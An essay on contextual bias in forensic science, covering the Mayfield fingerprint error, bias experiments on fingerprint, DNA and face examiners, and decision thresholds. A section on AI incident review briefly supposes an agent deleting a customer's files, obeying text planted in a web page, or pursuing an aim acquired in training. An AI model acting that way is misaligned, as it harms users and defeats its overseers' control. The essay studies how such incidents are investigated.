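# Contextual bias and sequential unmasking in forensic science, and their use in AI incident review

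## Forensic comparison, case context and the Mayfield error

Forensic comparison means judging whether two items come from the same source, such as a fingerprint from a crime scene and one taken from a suspect. Examiners call the item of unknown origin the trace and the known sample the reference. They often also learn contextual information, which is anything about the case beyond the item under examination, such as a suspect's confession or a colleague's earlier finding of a match. Contextual bias occurs when this information changes a judgement it should not affect. A 2004 misidentification by the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), part of the Justice Department, is an unusually well-documented example. The department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, reconstructed the error feature by feature in *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case*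 (2006).

### The identification of Brandon Mayfield

On 11 March 2004 bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. That day Spanish police searched a stolen van near one of the stations and found a blue plastic bag with detonators in it. They judged two of the fingerprints on the bag good enough to use, and sent digital images through Interpol, the international police organisation, to the FBI Laboratory. The Inspector General's *Chronology of Events Related to the Mayfield Case* follows one of the two, Latent Fingerprint 17, from there. ("Latent" is the examiners' word for a print that someone left by accident.)

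Terry Green, a supervisor in the laboratory's fingerprint units, marked seven features on the trace and searched FBI databases that held the prints of more than 47 million people. The software returned twenty candidates from the criminal file. Green thought the fourth-ranked one looked right, and on 16 March he concluded that it had the same source as the trace. Following the laboratory's usual practice, he then stopped checking the other candidates. By his own account, he knew only the person's FBI identification number at that point and that the reference print came from a left index finger. The finger belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon whose prints were on file because police had arrested him as a teenager in 1985.

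Laboratory rules required a second examiner to verify every identification. Michael Wieners, a unit chief, assigned this to John Massey, a retired FBI examiner with 35 years of experience who worked on contract. Massey confirmed the match on 19 March. According to *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up*, in the magazine Pacific Standard, he later acknowledged that he had known a colleague had already declared the match, but said he had felt no pressure to agree. Wieners reviewed the work and also accepted the match, although the upper left part of the trace, which corresponded to nothing on Mayfield's finger, gave him "heartburn from the get-go". Green attributed that part to a separate touch. Two other examiners looked at the prints informally and noticed dissimilarities, but neither had time for a full study. One told investigators that he might have mentioned his concerns to Green in passing.

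The FBI put Mayfield under 24-hour surveillance. On 13 April the Spanish police reported that their own comparison was negative. Green and Wieners looked again and did not change their conclusion, and two days later an FBI counterterrorism supervisor told colleagues that the laboratory was "absolutely confident". Wieners flew to Madrid to defend the identification, and the Spanish agreed to re-examine the print. Then reporters began asking about an American suspect, and on 6 May, earlier than planned, FBI agents arrested Mayfield as a material witness, someone US authorities may hold to secure their testimony.

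The judge let the defence choose its own fingerprint expert, Kenneth Moses, who testified on 19 May that the print came from Mayfield's left index finger. On the same day the Spanish police told the FBI that they had traced the print to the right middle finger of an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud, whose print also accounted for the troublesome upper left part. The judge released Mayfield to home detention the next day, and on 24 May the FBI withdrew the identification and apologised. Its examiners still could not agree on whose print it was. They declared the trace of "no value", and identified Daoud as its source only in June.

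### The four stages of a fingerprint comparison

The ridges on a fingertip form overall patterns, such as loops and arches, which many people share. Examiners rely mainly on smaller features, the points where a ridge ends or splits in two. A whole fingerprint may contain 75 to 175 of these. Pores and the shapes of ridge edges are smaller still, and examiners disagree about how reliable such detail is in a trace.

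A reference print usually shows most of the ridge detail clearly, because officials take it under controlled conditions. A trace may show only part of the finger. Plastic can wrinkle, a finger can slide or press twice, and the chemicals that make a print visible can fill gaps or break a continuous ridge, so an apparent ridge ending may be a place where the ridge failed to print. The examiner has to judge which marks reflect the skin itself and which come from the way the print was left or developed.

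The FBI and many other laboratories examine fingerprints in four stages, described in *Background for the Office of the Inspector General's Analysis of Fingerprint Issues*. In the analysis, the examiner studies the trace, decides whether it has enough detail to be worth comparing, and identifies its features. In the comparison, the examiner compares the trace and the reference side by side, ridge by ridge. In the evaluation, the examiner reaches one of three conclusions: same source, different sources, or inconclusive. In the verification, a second examiner checks the result.

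FBI examiners at the time stated an identification only as a certainty, and one unexplained difference between the prints was enough to rule it out. The rules required "sufficient" agreement but did not define the term or set a minimum number of matching features. They also set no standard for how good an explanation for a difference had to be.

Analysis of the trace comes first because someone who looks at the clear reference print first may then see its details in the murky trace. David Ashbaugh warned of this in a textbook that the FBI's procedures cited, and he advised writing down the analysis before comparison for complex prints and very serious cases. Working examiners described a looser process. John Vanderkolk, a consultant to the Inspector General, called the stages recurring and reversible, because a known print may draw attention to a real feature that the examiner had missed,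 and the first reading may need to change. FBI rules allowed such changes and did not require a record of the first reading.

### Reasoning backwards from the reference

The Inspector General's *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification* begins with the chance similarity between Mayfield's fingerprint and Daoud's. Green charted fifteen features that the trace seemed to share with Mayfield's finger, and ten of them were at or very near the position of a feature on Daoud's finger. The literature contained no demonstrated case of more than eight or nine such correspondences between different people. Database searches make such similarities more likely to turn up, since the software picks out the most similar prints among millions. Ken Smith, who had spent 14 years on a certification board that investigated mistaken identifications, recalled 25 to 30 of them, and all but one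 had started from a computer search.

The other five features did not exist on Daoud's finger, and the investigators and their consultants found little or no support for them in the trace when they examined it without any reference print. There was no evidence that Green had noticed them before he saw Mayfield's print. The Inspector General concluded that, once the ten real similarities had caught Green's attention, he reasoned backwards and read into the trace what Mayfield's print led him to expect.

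The seven features that Green marked for the database search give a cleaner test, because he marked them before seeing any candidate. After seeing Mayfield's print, he changed his reading of five of them in ways that made the trace more consistent with it. He reclassified four, for instance from a split ridge to an ending ridge, and moved one to a neighbouring ridge. Comparison with Daoud's finger later showed that his first reading had been right for four of the five changed features. Seven features from one case are a small sample, and the coding was never a full record of what Green saw. But investigators rarely learn the true source of a disputed trace, and here they could use it to check an examiner's judgement from before and after he saw the reference print.

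The same thing happened with the tiny details. Green told investigators that he had not looked for usable pores and ridge edges in the trace until he began the comparison. He and Wieners then counted those that seemed to agree with Mayfield's print and left out the many that did not. One pair of dots, which Wieners had found very persuasive, appeared in a rolled print from Mayfield's army service but not in the flat impression from the same day. None of these details matched anything on Daoud's finger.

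The Inspector General judged that Green would probably have avoided reasoning backwards if he had first documented what he could clearly see in the trace. The Office recommended, among other things, this kind of record and verification by a second examiner who does not know the first one's conclusion. The FBI later changed its procedures.

### The part that the case story played

There is little evidence that the examiners matched Mayfield because he was a Muslim or because the crime was so terrible. Nobody in the laboratory knew his religion when Massey verified the match. Green had searched at least seven other prints from the same investigation, under the same pressure, and had declared no match for any of them.

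A panel of seven fingerprint experts, which the FBI convened in June 2004, gave more weight to pressure than the Inspector General did, and thought that knowledge of Green's conclusion had tainted the later examinations. The Inspector General, who had more material and more time, found too little evidence to say that either factor caused the error. That finding does little to rule them out, because Massey declined to be interviewed and had left no notes of his reasoning, and Wieners said that knowing his colleagues' conclusions had biased him. Since becoming unit chief in 2001, Wieners had never had to settle a disagreement between an examiner and a verifier, though his unit had made thousands of identifications.

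The Inspector General also thought it significant that Moses, who was independent of the FBI, had reached the same answer. But Moses knew the FBI's result, and he later described the moment at which his mind shifted "toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". His error counts against the idea that loyalty to colleagues was necessary for the mistake, but it cannot show that knowing the FBI's answer had no effect.

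Case context probably did matter later. By the time of the Spanish objection, the examiners had learned that Mayfield was a Muslim and had once represented a convicted terrorist. Wieners admitted that the laboratory might have re-examined the print with more scepticism if the suspect had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from American advertising. The Inspector General concluded that these facts had likely contributed to the failure to reconsider, though less than the similarity of the prints and the laboratory's faith in its own infallibility.

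### Bias, incompetence and fraud

Contextual bias can affect an examiner who is both skilled and honest. It moves the examiner's judgement towards the answer that the context suggests, and the examiner may not notice. This differs from incompetence, where the examiner lacks the skill to read the material and will make mistakes whatever the context, and from fraud, where the examiner knowingly reports a conclusion that the evidence does not support.

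Green's record fits bias better than either alternative. He had the skill, since he had read most of the disputed features correctly before he saw the reference. He also showed the match to a colleague, who said he did so out of pride, and someone hiding a fabrication would be unlikely to do that. Carelessness is harder to distinguish from bias. *Report Says Mistaken Arrest Was Due to FBI's Sloppy Work* (Los Angeles Times, 2006) summed up the official findings as sloppiness and arrogance but no broken laws, and the Inspector General thought that stricter use of the existing method could have prevented the error.

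Fingerprint examiners have argued heatedly over the distinction. Martin Leadbetter, chairman of the UK's Fingerprint Society, wrote in 2007 that an examiner who could be swayed by stories and gory images was either incapable of the work or too immature for it. Itiel Dror, a cognitive neuroscientist who used the Mayfield story in an experiment on examiners, told Pacific Standard that bias comes with expertise and is not a personal fault. On Leadbetter's view, a laboratory should find and remove its weak examiners. Dror's view implies that their replacements would err in the same way, so the laboratory has to control what examiners know and when they learn it.

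The Mayfield case supports Dror's view, because four experienced examiners made the same mistake, but it doesn't settle the matter. After Wieners's presentation in Madrid, three Spanish teams re-examined the print knowing the FBI's position and still rejected the match, so some examiners can resist the influence of context.

### DNA mixtures

Like fingerprints, DNA traces can be ambiguous. A DNA profile records the lengths of short repeating sequences at a set of places in the genome, often about twenty. Each person has two versions at each place, one from each parent, and the two may be the same length. An instrument shows the lengths as peaks on a chart. When a sample contains plenty of DNA from only one person, examiners have little reason to disagree about the chart.

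A DNA mixture is a sample that contains DNA from two or more people, such as a swab from a door handle. Suppose the chart shows three peaks at one place in the DNA and the analyst assumes two contributors. Six different pairs of profiles would produce those peaks. Peak heights help to separate the contributors, because a person who left more DNA produces taller peaks. In a very small sample, however, a real peak may fail to appear, and the copying process can add false ones. If the suspect has a version of the DNA at that place that doesn't appear on the chart, the analyst must decide whether this excludes the suspect or whether the peak dropped out. An analyst who has already seen the suspect's profile is in Green's position, because they can easily use it to resolve whatever is unclear in the trace.

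### Reviewing AI incidents

An AI incident review is an investigation into what happened, and why, after an AI system has misbehaved in use or in testing. The system may be a chatbot that gave dangerous advice, or an agent (a model that acts through software tools) that deleted a customer's files. The investigators may be the developer's staff, outside evaluators, or other AI agents that read the records for them.

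AI incident investigators work mainly from transcripts, which contain the text the model received and produced, including any written reasoning and commands. Logs from the surrounding software show which commands ran, when, and with what permissions. The prompts contain the developer's standing instructions and the user's requests. Investigators with access to the model itself can also study the numerical activity inside the network as it produces an answer. All of this evidence is open to interpretation. An agent that deleted files may have misread a vague instruction, obeyed text that an outsider planted in a web page, received a wrong file path from a faulty tool, or pursued an aim it acquired in training. The same few lines of transcript can fit several of these explanations, and a model's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to the computation behind its action.

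Investigators of failures tend to form a theory early. In its press release of 24 May 2004, the FBI blamed the Mayfield error on a poor image of the print. The bureau dropped that explanation within days, and the Inspector General also rejected it. AI investigators usually have a theory before they examine the record, because somebody had to notice the failure and describe it. A report that "the agent ignored its instructions" describes both an event and its supposed cause. A manager who passes the report to the security team, or to the team that trains the model, has already partly accepted a diagnosis by choosing that team. The effect is stronger when the record of a long agent run is far too big to read through, because investigators often search first for whatever the reporter suspected. The reporter may well be right, and may know the system better than anyone else. The report is also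 often the only clue to where in the record the failure lies, so investigators can seldom do without it.

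## Experiments in which examiners changed their conclusions

The Mayfield inquiry could not separate the influence of the case story from that of the chance resemblance between two men's fingerprints, because the later examiners encountered both at once. An experiment can separate them by keeping the prints the same and changing what the examiner hears about them. Some researchers give each examiner the same item twice, with a different story the second time, and compare the two conclusions. Others divide people into groups and tell the story to only some of them. The best-known results on working fingerprint examiners come from the first method, which needs few participants, and critics have objected to the small numbers ever since.

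### The Madrid story, told to five examiners

David Charlton ran a British police fingerprint laboratory and edited the Fingerprint Society's journal when Itiel Dror proposed testing whether examiners would stand by their old conclusions. According to Pacific Standard, Charlton was certain that they would and urged Dror not to waste his time. This counts slightly in the experiment's favour, since Charlton helped run it and expected to find no changed conclusions.

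*Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (Dror, Charlton and Péron, 2006) describes a covert test of fingerprint examiners. Volunteers agreed in writing to be tested at any time over the next twelve months without their knowledge. For each of five volunteers, the researchers found a pair of prints that the same examiner had declared a match in a real case in 2000. A colleague brought the examiner the pair, with the trace in its original form, and said that these were the prints the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid investigation. The researchers had picked people who did not know what Mayfield's print looked like. The examiners had their usual equipment and as much time as they wanted, and were told to ignore the background and judge only the prints.

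One examiner again called their pair a match, three called theirs a definite non-match, and one could not decide. *A biased opinion* (Stevenage and Bennett, 2017) wrongly reports three undecided and one non-match, which makes the result look milder. The researchers had also sent all five pairs, without any story, to two outside examiners, each with more than 20 years' experience. Both judged every pair a match, so the three non-matches were very probably errors.

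Examiners sometimes change their conclusions even when nobody has told them anything about the case. Kassin, Dror and Kukucka (2013) cite a 2012 experiment by Bradford Ulery and colleagues in which examiners who saw the same prints again reached a different conclusion about one time in ten. If this ordinary inconsistency were the only cause, four or more of five examiners would change their conclusions in about one in 2,000 such experiments. Five examiners are therefore enough to show that something else influenced them, but far too few to show how often such a story would influence examiners in general. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval for four out of five runs from 28 per cent to over 99 per cent. Dror and colleagues defended their experiment on similar grounds, arguing that even if they had tested ten times as many examiners and none of the extra ones had changed their minds,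 roughly a tenth of the group would still have been open to influence.

The lack of a control condition is a more serious weakness than the sample. No examiner re-examined an old match with a neutral story or no story, so the only estimate of ordinary inconsistency comes from a different experiment with different prints. Five years had also passed since the first judgements.

The colleague's story concerned one of the most famous fingerprint errors, so an examiner who believed it had very good reason to think that the prints did not match, even though that reason did not come from the prints. Examiners seldom receive context that points so strongly to one answer. The researchers acknowledged that the context they used was strong and misleading, and said that later studies should test subtler ones.

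### Ordinary case details and the figure of 17 per cent

Dror and Charlton used more ordinary context in *Why Experts Make Errors* (2006). Six examiners each received eight pairs of prints from their own past cases, which their supervisor presented as new work. Four had been matches and four exclusions, and the examiner had originally rated half of each set difficult and half easy. The supervisor gave no context for four of the pairs. For the other four, the supervisor added the kind of detail that often reaches a laboratory, such as that the suspect had confessed or had been in custody at the time of the crime. The detail always suggested the opposite of the examiner's earlier conclusion.

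Six examiners with eight pairs each made 48 decisions, and six of these differed from the original ones. That is 12.5 per cent. Later papers tend to quote 17 per cent, as do Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*. Both figures are correct, but they have different denominators:

| | Decisions | Changed | Share |
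|---|---|---|---|
| With case details | 24 | 4 | 17% |
| Without case details | 24 | 2 | 8% |
| All | 48 | 6 | 12.5% |

The 17 per cent figure overstates the effect of context, because examiners also changed 8 per cent of their decisions when given no case details, close to the one in ten that Ulery and colleagues observed. That leaves a difference of two decisions to attribute to the case details. If the six changes had fallen at random among the 48 trials, four or more would have landed in the half with case details about one time in three.

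The changes were also unevenly spread across the examiners. Two repeated all eight of their conclusions, three changed one each, and one changed three. All but one of the changes were on pairs that the examiner had previously rated difficult. The exception was the most striking result in the experiment, although it was only one decision by one person. An examiner who had called an easy pair a match excluded it after hearing something that suggested exclusion.

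The experiment is better evidence that examiners are inconsistent than that ordinary case details bias them, although people have often cited it as evidence of bias. The Madrid experiment supports the claim of bias more strongly, but only for examiners given an extreme story.

### Seventeen DNA analysts and one rape case

DNA analysis had a reputation for being immune to contextual bias. Dror and Hampikian (2011), in *Subjectivity and bias in forensic DNA mixture interpretation*, tested that reputation with a real case, using records they obtained under the freedom of information law of the US state of Georgia. Several men had raped a woman. One of them admitted it and agreed to testify against other suspects in return for a lighter sentence. The men he named denied involvement. State law required corroboration of his testimony, so the prosecution needed the DNA evidence. The laboratory's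 analysts, who knew the case story, concluded that the suspects could not be excluded as contributors to the DNA mixture.

Dror and Hampikian gave the same charts to 17 other analysts, who all did casework at one accredited government laboratory in North America and had nine years' experience on average. These analysts received the DNA profiles of the victim and three suspects, along with technical details such as the concentration of DNA in the sample, but nothing about the plea deal. The question that mattered concerned one of the suspects. Twelve analysts excluded him, four found the evidence inconclusive, and one agreed with the original laboratory that he could not be excluded. (One sentence of the article gives fourteen exclusions, which must be a slip, since the three groups have to add up to seventeen.)

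Seventeen analysts from a single laboratory followed the same guidelines, looked at the same charts and gave three different answers, so reading a mixture like this one involves personal judgement. Dror and Hampikian point to an even wider spread in work by John Butler of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, who sent identical mixture data to many laboratories. The laboratories' estimates of how rarely a random person would fit the mixture ranged from 1 in 434,600 to about 1 in a million billion.

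The claim that the plea deal biased the original analysts is much weaker, because Dror and Hampikian did not randomly assign analysts to hear about it. They compared seventeen analysts who had not heard about the deal with the few who had handled the case. The two groups may also have differed in training, in the guidelines they followed, in the year they did the work and in what they stood to lose from a mistake, and any of these could have led them to different conclusions. If the researchers had instead told a randomly chosen half of one group about the deal, these other differences would have tended to cancel out.

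The way the case was chosen may also explain the disagreement. One of the seventeen analysts reached the original laboratory's conclusion from the charts alone, so an analyst can reach it without knowing the background of the case. Among thousands of cases with DNA mixtures, a few will by chance have gone to analysts who read them unusually, and those are the cases that look questionable afterwards and attract researchers. If this was such a case, most of any new panel would have disagreed with the original laboratory, whatever the laboratory's analysts had known.

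Dror and Hampikian wrote that the context "may have" biased the interpretation, and that studies of real casework make firm scientific conclusions hard to draw. Stewart and Kukucka summarise the result less cautiously, as if a randomised experiment had shown that analysts formed different opinions of the mixture if they knew about the plea bargain.

### Context that made examiners more cautious

*Testing for Potential Contextual Bias Effects During the Verification Stage* (Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim, 2009) used separate groups and a control to study verification, the check by a second examiner. Forty-three fingerprint specialists received six pairs of prints, three matching and three not. Sixteen also received a worksheet and an official report, supposedly by an internationally famous expert working on a real case. Twelve received a worksheet supposedly by an ordinary trained examiner.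 The other fifteen, the control group, saw only the prints. The study repeated the same three conditions with 86 medical students who had no fingerprint training.

The supposed earlier conclusions influenced both groups, the students more strongly. The earlier conclusions made the specialists more reluctant to declare a match but did not lead them to declare false ones. According to Stevenage and Bennett, the specialists chose "inconclusive" more often when the earlier examiner had supposedly been cautious too. The specialists made 4 errors and the students 46, although there were only twice as many students.

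This result complicates the lesson of the Mayfield case. Knowing a colleague's conclusion did affect experts, so the effect counts as contextual bias, but it pushed them towards the safer kind of mistake. That mistake can still harm an innocent suspect whose finger plainly did not leave the print, because an "inconclusive", unlike an exclusion, leaves the suspicion standing. The figure of 4 errors against 46 compares specialists with students, so it shows mainly that training works. Four errors in total are too few to tell whether specialists who saw a worksheet made more errors than specialists who saw none.

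Glenn Langenburg had found a similar asymmetry in a smaller experiment, also published in 2009, in which six experts checked one another's work knowing who had done it and what the conclusion was. They caught all nine false matches but repeated all six false exclusions. One plausible explanation is that checkers examine matches more carefully than exclusions. But the six missed matches may have been so hard to see that anyone would have missed them, even without knowing a colleague's conclusion.

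Lisa Hall and Emma Player (2008) gave 70 fingerprint experts from London's Metropolitan Police the same partial print on a £50 note, telling half that the case was a forgery and half that it was a murder. Experts reported that the murder had affected them, but the two groups reached much the same conclusions. According to Stevenage and Bennett, Dror replied that some participants might not have noticed the case details, and the legal scholar Michael Saks replied that they might have talked to one another. Both also thought that experts are on their guard when they know they are in an experiment. With 35 experts in each group, the study could reliably detect only a large difference, of about 30 percentage points.

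A simpler way to reconcile Hall and Player with the Madrid experiment is that the context in Hall and Player did not suggest an answer. An examiner who hears that the crime was a murder knows that more is at stake, but not whose print is on the note. The colleague who mentioned Madrid had in effect supplied the conclusion. The severity of the crime may matter more at an earlier stage, when examiners decide whether a print is fit for comparison. In a 2015 experiment by Earwaker and colleagues, participants accepted more poor prints when they believed the case was a murder than when they believed it was a theft from a car.

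The best-controlled evidence on experts concerns the software that searches fingerprint databases. In 2012 Dror and three colleagues shuffled the ranked lists of candidates that this software produces and gave them to 23 practising examiners, so a print's position on the list contained no information about whether it matched. Although position was only a weak suggestion, the examiners spent longer on whichever print came first and, as Stewart and Kukucka report, identified it more often, whether or not it was the right one. They also made more false identifications near the top of the list, even when the true match was further down.

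### Why the difficulty of the item matters

Context has the most influence on difficult items. In a 2005 experiment by Dror and colleagues, 27 students judged 96 pairs of fingerprints presented with stories and photographs of varying emotional force. Pictures of a victim's injuries made the students more likely to call a pair a match, but only when the pair was ambiguous. Other researchers have reported that context also had more influence when bitemarks were distorted or polygraph charts were inconclusive.

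One weakness of the 2005 experiment was that its easy non-matches had different overall patterns, such as a loop and a whorl, which a working examiner would reject at a glance. Stevenage and Bennett therefore used only pairs that shared a pattern, and made the task harder by shortening the viewing time, which they could measure exactly. They trained 48 students for about twenty minutes with slides that drew on interviews with twelve fingerprint analysts. Each student then judged 72 pairs, half of them matching. Half of the students had unlimited time, and the other half had two seconds per pair.

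Every pair came with the result of a fictitious DNA test in a murder case. The result was a match between the suspect and the killer for a third of the pairs, no match for another third, and unclear for the rest. The researchers made the DNA result misleading as often as it was right. The table shows the students' accuracy relative to their accuracy when the DNA result was unclear.

| Pair and viewing time | DNA result that agreed with the truth | DNA result that contradicted the truth |
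|---|---|---|
| Matching, unlimited time | No difference | No difference |
| Matching, two seconds | No difference | Less accurate |
| Non-matching, unlimited time | No difference | Less accurate |
| Non-matching, two seconds | More accurate | No difference |

The students tended to answer "match" whatever they saw, which helps explain the pattern. Matching pairs with unlimited time were therefore the easiest condition, and the DNA result made no difference there. As the task became harder, students given a false DNA result began to get fewer answers right. Non-matching pairs at two seconds were the hardest. Students did so badly on these that a false result could hardly lower their accuracy further, but a true one could raise it.

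Even here, the support for the role of difficulty is a little weak. The evidence that time pressure altered the effect of the DNA result fell just short of the conventional threshold for significance when the researchers averaged over students (p = 0.068), though it passed comfortably when they averaged over the pairs of prints (p = 0.009). The students also had only two answers to choose from, so they could not switch to "inconclusive" in response to context, as Langenburg's specialists had. The researchers also point out that examiners take far longer than two seconds.

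### Two experiments with faces

Police forces increasingly search for suspects with face recognition software, which compares a picture from a security camera with a database and returns a list of similar faces. A person then decides whether any of them is the suspect. The task resembles Green's search of the FBI's fingerprint files, and in 2025 two teams tested whether context affects the person's decision.

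Stewart and Kukucka recruited 149 Americans online and showed them a real surveillance picture with three candidates supposedly found by facial recognition software. All three were innocent lookalikes taken from the internet. In one task, each face came with a randomly assigned biographical detail: the man had committed similar crimes before, had been in prison at the time of this one, or had served in the military. Of the 84 people who picked somebody, 51 per cent chose the man said to have committed similar crimes, compared with the third expected by chance.

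In the other task, the faces came with confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84, again assigned at random. People rated the face with the highest score as the most similar to the surveillance picture, giving it 4.2 on average on a seven-point scale, against 3.2 for the face with the lowest. But when they had to choose a culprit, they picked the three faces about equally often. Stewart and Kukucka suggest that a story may persuade people more than a number does. They cannot be sure, because the biography task used only Black men's faces and the score task only white men's, and most of the participants were white. People find faces of other races harder to tell apart, so the difference between the tasks may again be due to how hard the faces were to compare.

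Another reason for caution is that only 21 of the 149 participants made fewer than two mistakes on a simple check of whether they had read the material. About a quarter of those who picked somebody chose the man who had been in prison when the crime took place. Stewart and Kukucka think that inattention made the effect look smaller than it is, and they may well be right, but it also made the volunteers a poor stand-in for people doing the job.

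*The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (Curley, Breese and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 195 online volunteers. They watched short clips of a man walking down a corridor, each followed by a photograph, and said whether the photograph showed the same man. Before some of the photographs, they read that a "super-recogniser", a person with an exceptional memory for faces, had judged the two to match or not to match. These verdicts were wrong half the time. When the photograph showed the same man, volunteers were correct on 82 per cent of trials without a verdict and 76 per cent after a false "no match" verdict. When it showed someone else, a false "match" verdict lowered accuracy from 79 to 76 per cent, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

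These effects are modest, and they do not fit neatly with the fingerprint work on difficulty. Half of the volunteers saw blurrier videos, and the verdicts influenced them no more than they influenced the others. The blurring may have been too mild to test this, since it lowered overall accuracy only from 82 to 78 per cent. Curley and colleagues also concluded, from a standard test of face memory, that skill with faces does not protect against bias. But only one volunteer scored like a super-recogniser, and the scores did not predict even overall performance in the experiment. The result is therefore weak evidence about people who are very good at the task.

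It is generally unclear whether professionals react as untrained volunteers do. Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2019 experiment at a mock crime scene, in which misleading information influenced experienced investigators as much as students. They describe it as the only direct comparison of experts and novices, but Langenburg and colleagues had compared experts with students ten years earlier and found that the students were more easily influenced.

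### The dispute over the evidence

In February 2009 the US National Academy of Sciences called for more research on bias in a report on forensic science that drew on Dror's experiments. A month later the International Association for Identification, whose members include many fingerprint examiners, wrote to the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee that the concerns about contextual bias rested on "poorly structured research". Dror told Pacific Standard that some laboratories were doing "defensive research", in-house studies that seemed designed to show that there was no problem.

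Dror's critics had a point that few examiners had been tested. *Meta-Analytically Quantifying the Reliability and Biasability of Forensic Experts* (Dror and Rosenthal, 2008) estimated the size of the effect by pooling comparisons in which experts had unknowingly judged the same material twice. Pooling gets more information from small experiments, but it doesn't increase the number of people tested. In 2009 Dror's covert experiments on fingerprint examiners were still the only ones of their kind, and the two from 2006 had eleven participants in total. Stevenage and Bennett (2017) observed that most demonstrations of the effect came from one laboratory and used either students or a few experts.

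Curley and colleagues quote a 2019 systematic review in which Glinda Cooper and Vanessa Meterko reported that "29 studies in 14 disciplines" of forensic science showed the influence of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Researchers have now found effects in fields including toxicology, the study of bones and digital forensics. So many different groups of experts are unlikely to all show the effect by chance, and the breadth of the work answers the complaint that the evidence all depends on Dror's studies.

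The count of 29 studies across 14 disciplines, about two per discipline, does not show how large the effect of context is. An experiment with five people counts as much as one with seventy, and experiments that find no effect tend to be harder to publish, so they are easily missed. The experiments also cannot show how often context changes conclusions in real cases. Estimating that would require knowing how often examiners receive suggestive information, how often it is misleading, and how many of their items are hard enough for it to matter.

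Measuring the effect of context directly would require a great many examiners. Telling a change rate of 17 per cent from one of 8 per cent, with the usual protection against chance results, takes roughly 240 decisions with context and 240 without. Dror and Charlton had 24 of each. Researchers would also have to find old cases that each examiner had already judged and slip them into the examiner's normal work unnoticed. Dror and colleagues thought that even fifty participants were unrealistic under those conditions. The best covert experiments are therefore small, and the larger experiments mostly test people who know they are taking part in a study.

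### Changed conclusions and wrong ones

An examiner who changes a conclusion has not necessarily made a mistake. The experiment with 48 decisions compared each examiner's judgements with their own earlier ones, so some of the changes may have been corrections. A reversal shows only that one of the two conclusions was wrong. A move from "match" to "inconclusive" does not show even that, since the examiner may only have become more careful. The DNA experiment has the same limitation, because nobody knows for certain whether the suspect contributed to the mixture, and agreement among twelve of the seventeen examiners does not prove it either way.

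Only experiments with a known correct answer can show that context causes errors. The students who read false DNA results became less accurate, as did the volunteers who read false verdicts from a super-recogniser. In the Madrid experiment, the correct answer rests on the judgement of the original examiner and the two outside experts, which is about the best evidence available for prints from real crimes. But in all three experiments the researchers chose how often the context would be misleading. In real investigations, a suspect who has confessed is usually guilty, and a DNA match usually points to the right person. An examiner who gave some weight to such information might well be right more often than one who ignored it.

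Dror (2010), in *Why Must Forensic Practice Be Based on Cognitive Bias Research*, counts it as a common misconception that bias is the same thing as error. A biased examiner gives the correct answer when the context happens to point the same way as the evidence. Stewart and Kukucka argue that such an answer is worthless because it does not come from the examiner's expertise. That is too strong if the examiner has also looked properly at the prints, but they are right to worry about counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a detective mentions to a fingerprint examiner that DNA has already linked the suspect to the scene, and the examiner, who was undecided about a smudged print, declares a match. A jury will take the DNA result and the fingerprint as independent confirmation of each other. If the DNA laboratory turns out to have mixed up its samples, the fingerprint match will still be on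 the record, and nobody will know that it depended on the same mistake.

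## How context changes a judgement

A detective's remark that DNA has already linked the suspect to the scene can make an undecided fingerprint examiner confident of a match in several ways. The examiner may see the same resemblance as before but decide that it is now enough, see more resemblance than the trace contains, or stop looking for differences. Colleagues who hear about the match can then be swayed in the same ways. A precaution against one of these errors may not prevent the others.

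### A lower decision threshold

The decision threshold is the strength of evidence an examiner needs to move from "cannot tell" to a definite conclusion. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of decisions made on uncertain evidence, separates this threshold from the examiner's ability to tell two kinds of item apart.

Suppose an examiner mentally gives every pair of prints a similarity score. Pairs from different fingers score 0 on average, and pairs from the same finger score 2. Both kinds vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1, so some pairs from different fingers score higher than some pairs from the same finger. The examiner declares a match whenever the score exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 2.0, the examiner correctly matches 50 per cent of pairs from the same finger and wrongly matches 2.3 per cent of pairs from different fingers. The examiner then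 hears that the suspect has confessed, and the threshold drops to 1.5. Correct matches rise to 69 per cent and false matches to 6.7 per cent.

The examiner can tell fingerprints apart as well as before, but a reported match is now weaker evidence. Its strength is measured by the likelihood ratio, which is the rate of correct identifications divided by the rate of false ones. This ratio is how many times more probable a reported match is if the prints come from the same person than if they come from different people. It falls from about 22 to about 10. Readers of the report can't see the change, because the examiner writes "match" in both cases.

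William Thompson (2023), in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, fitted a model of this kind to a large accuracy test in which fingerprint examiners judged pairs whose true source the researchers knew. The examiners' threshold for a match was strict, at 2.97 standard deviations above the average different-source pair, so they were about 500 times as likely to declare a match for a same-source pair as for a different-source pair. Lowering the threshold by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation would halve that ratio, and lowering it to 2 would bring the ratio below 40. The exact numbers depend on the data, but relaxing a strict threshold makes a match weaker evidence because the rate of false identifications starts close to zero, where even a modest relaxation can multiply it, while the rate of correct identifications is already high and can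 rise only a little.

These calculations describe what a shift in threshold would do if it happened, and Thompson acknowledges that little is known about where examiners set their thresholds in real cases. There is some experimental evidence that thresholds shift. *Assessing cognitive bias in forensic decisions*, by Curley, Munro and colleagues, reviews a study by Searston, Tangen and Eva in which participants declared more fingerprint matches when the crime was serious, but their overall accuracy didn't change. A shift in threshold would produce that pattern.

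### The same accuracy with different mistakes

A threshold can move without affecting accuracy. If the imaginary examiner judges equal numbers of same-source and different-source pairs, and anything short of a match counts as a non-match, thresholds of 1.5 and 0.5 both produce correct answers 81 per cent of the time. But the examiner falsely identifies 6.7 per cent of the different-source pairs at 1.5 and 31 per cent at 0.5. At the lower threshold the examiner also misses fewer true matches, which offsets the extra false ones.

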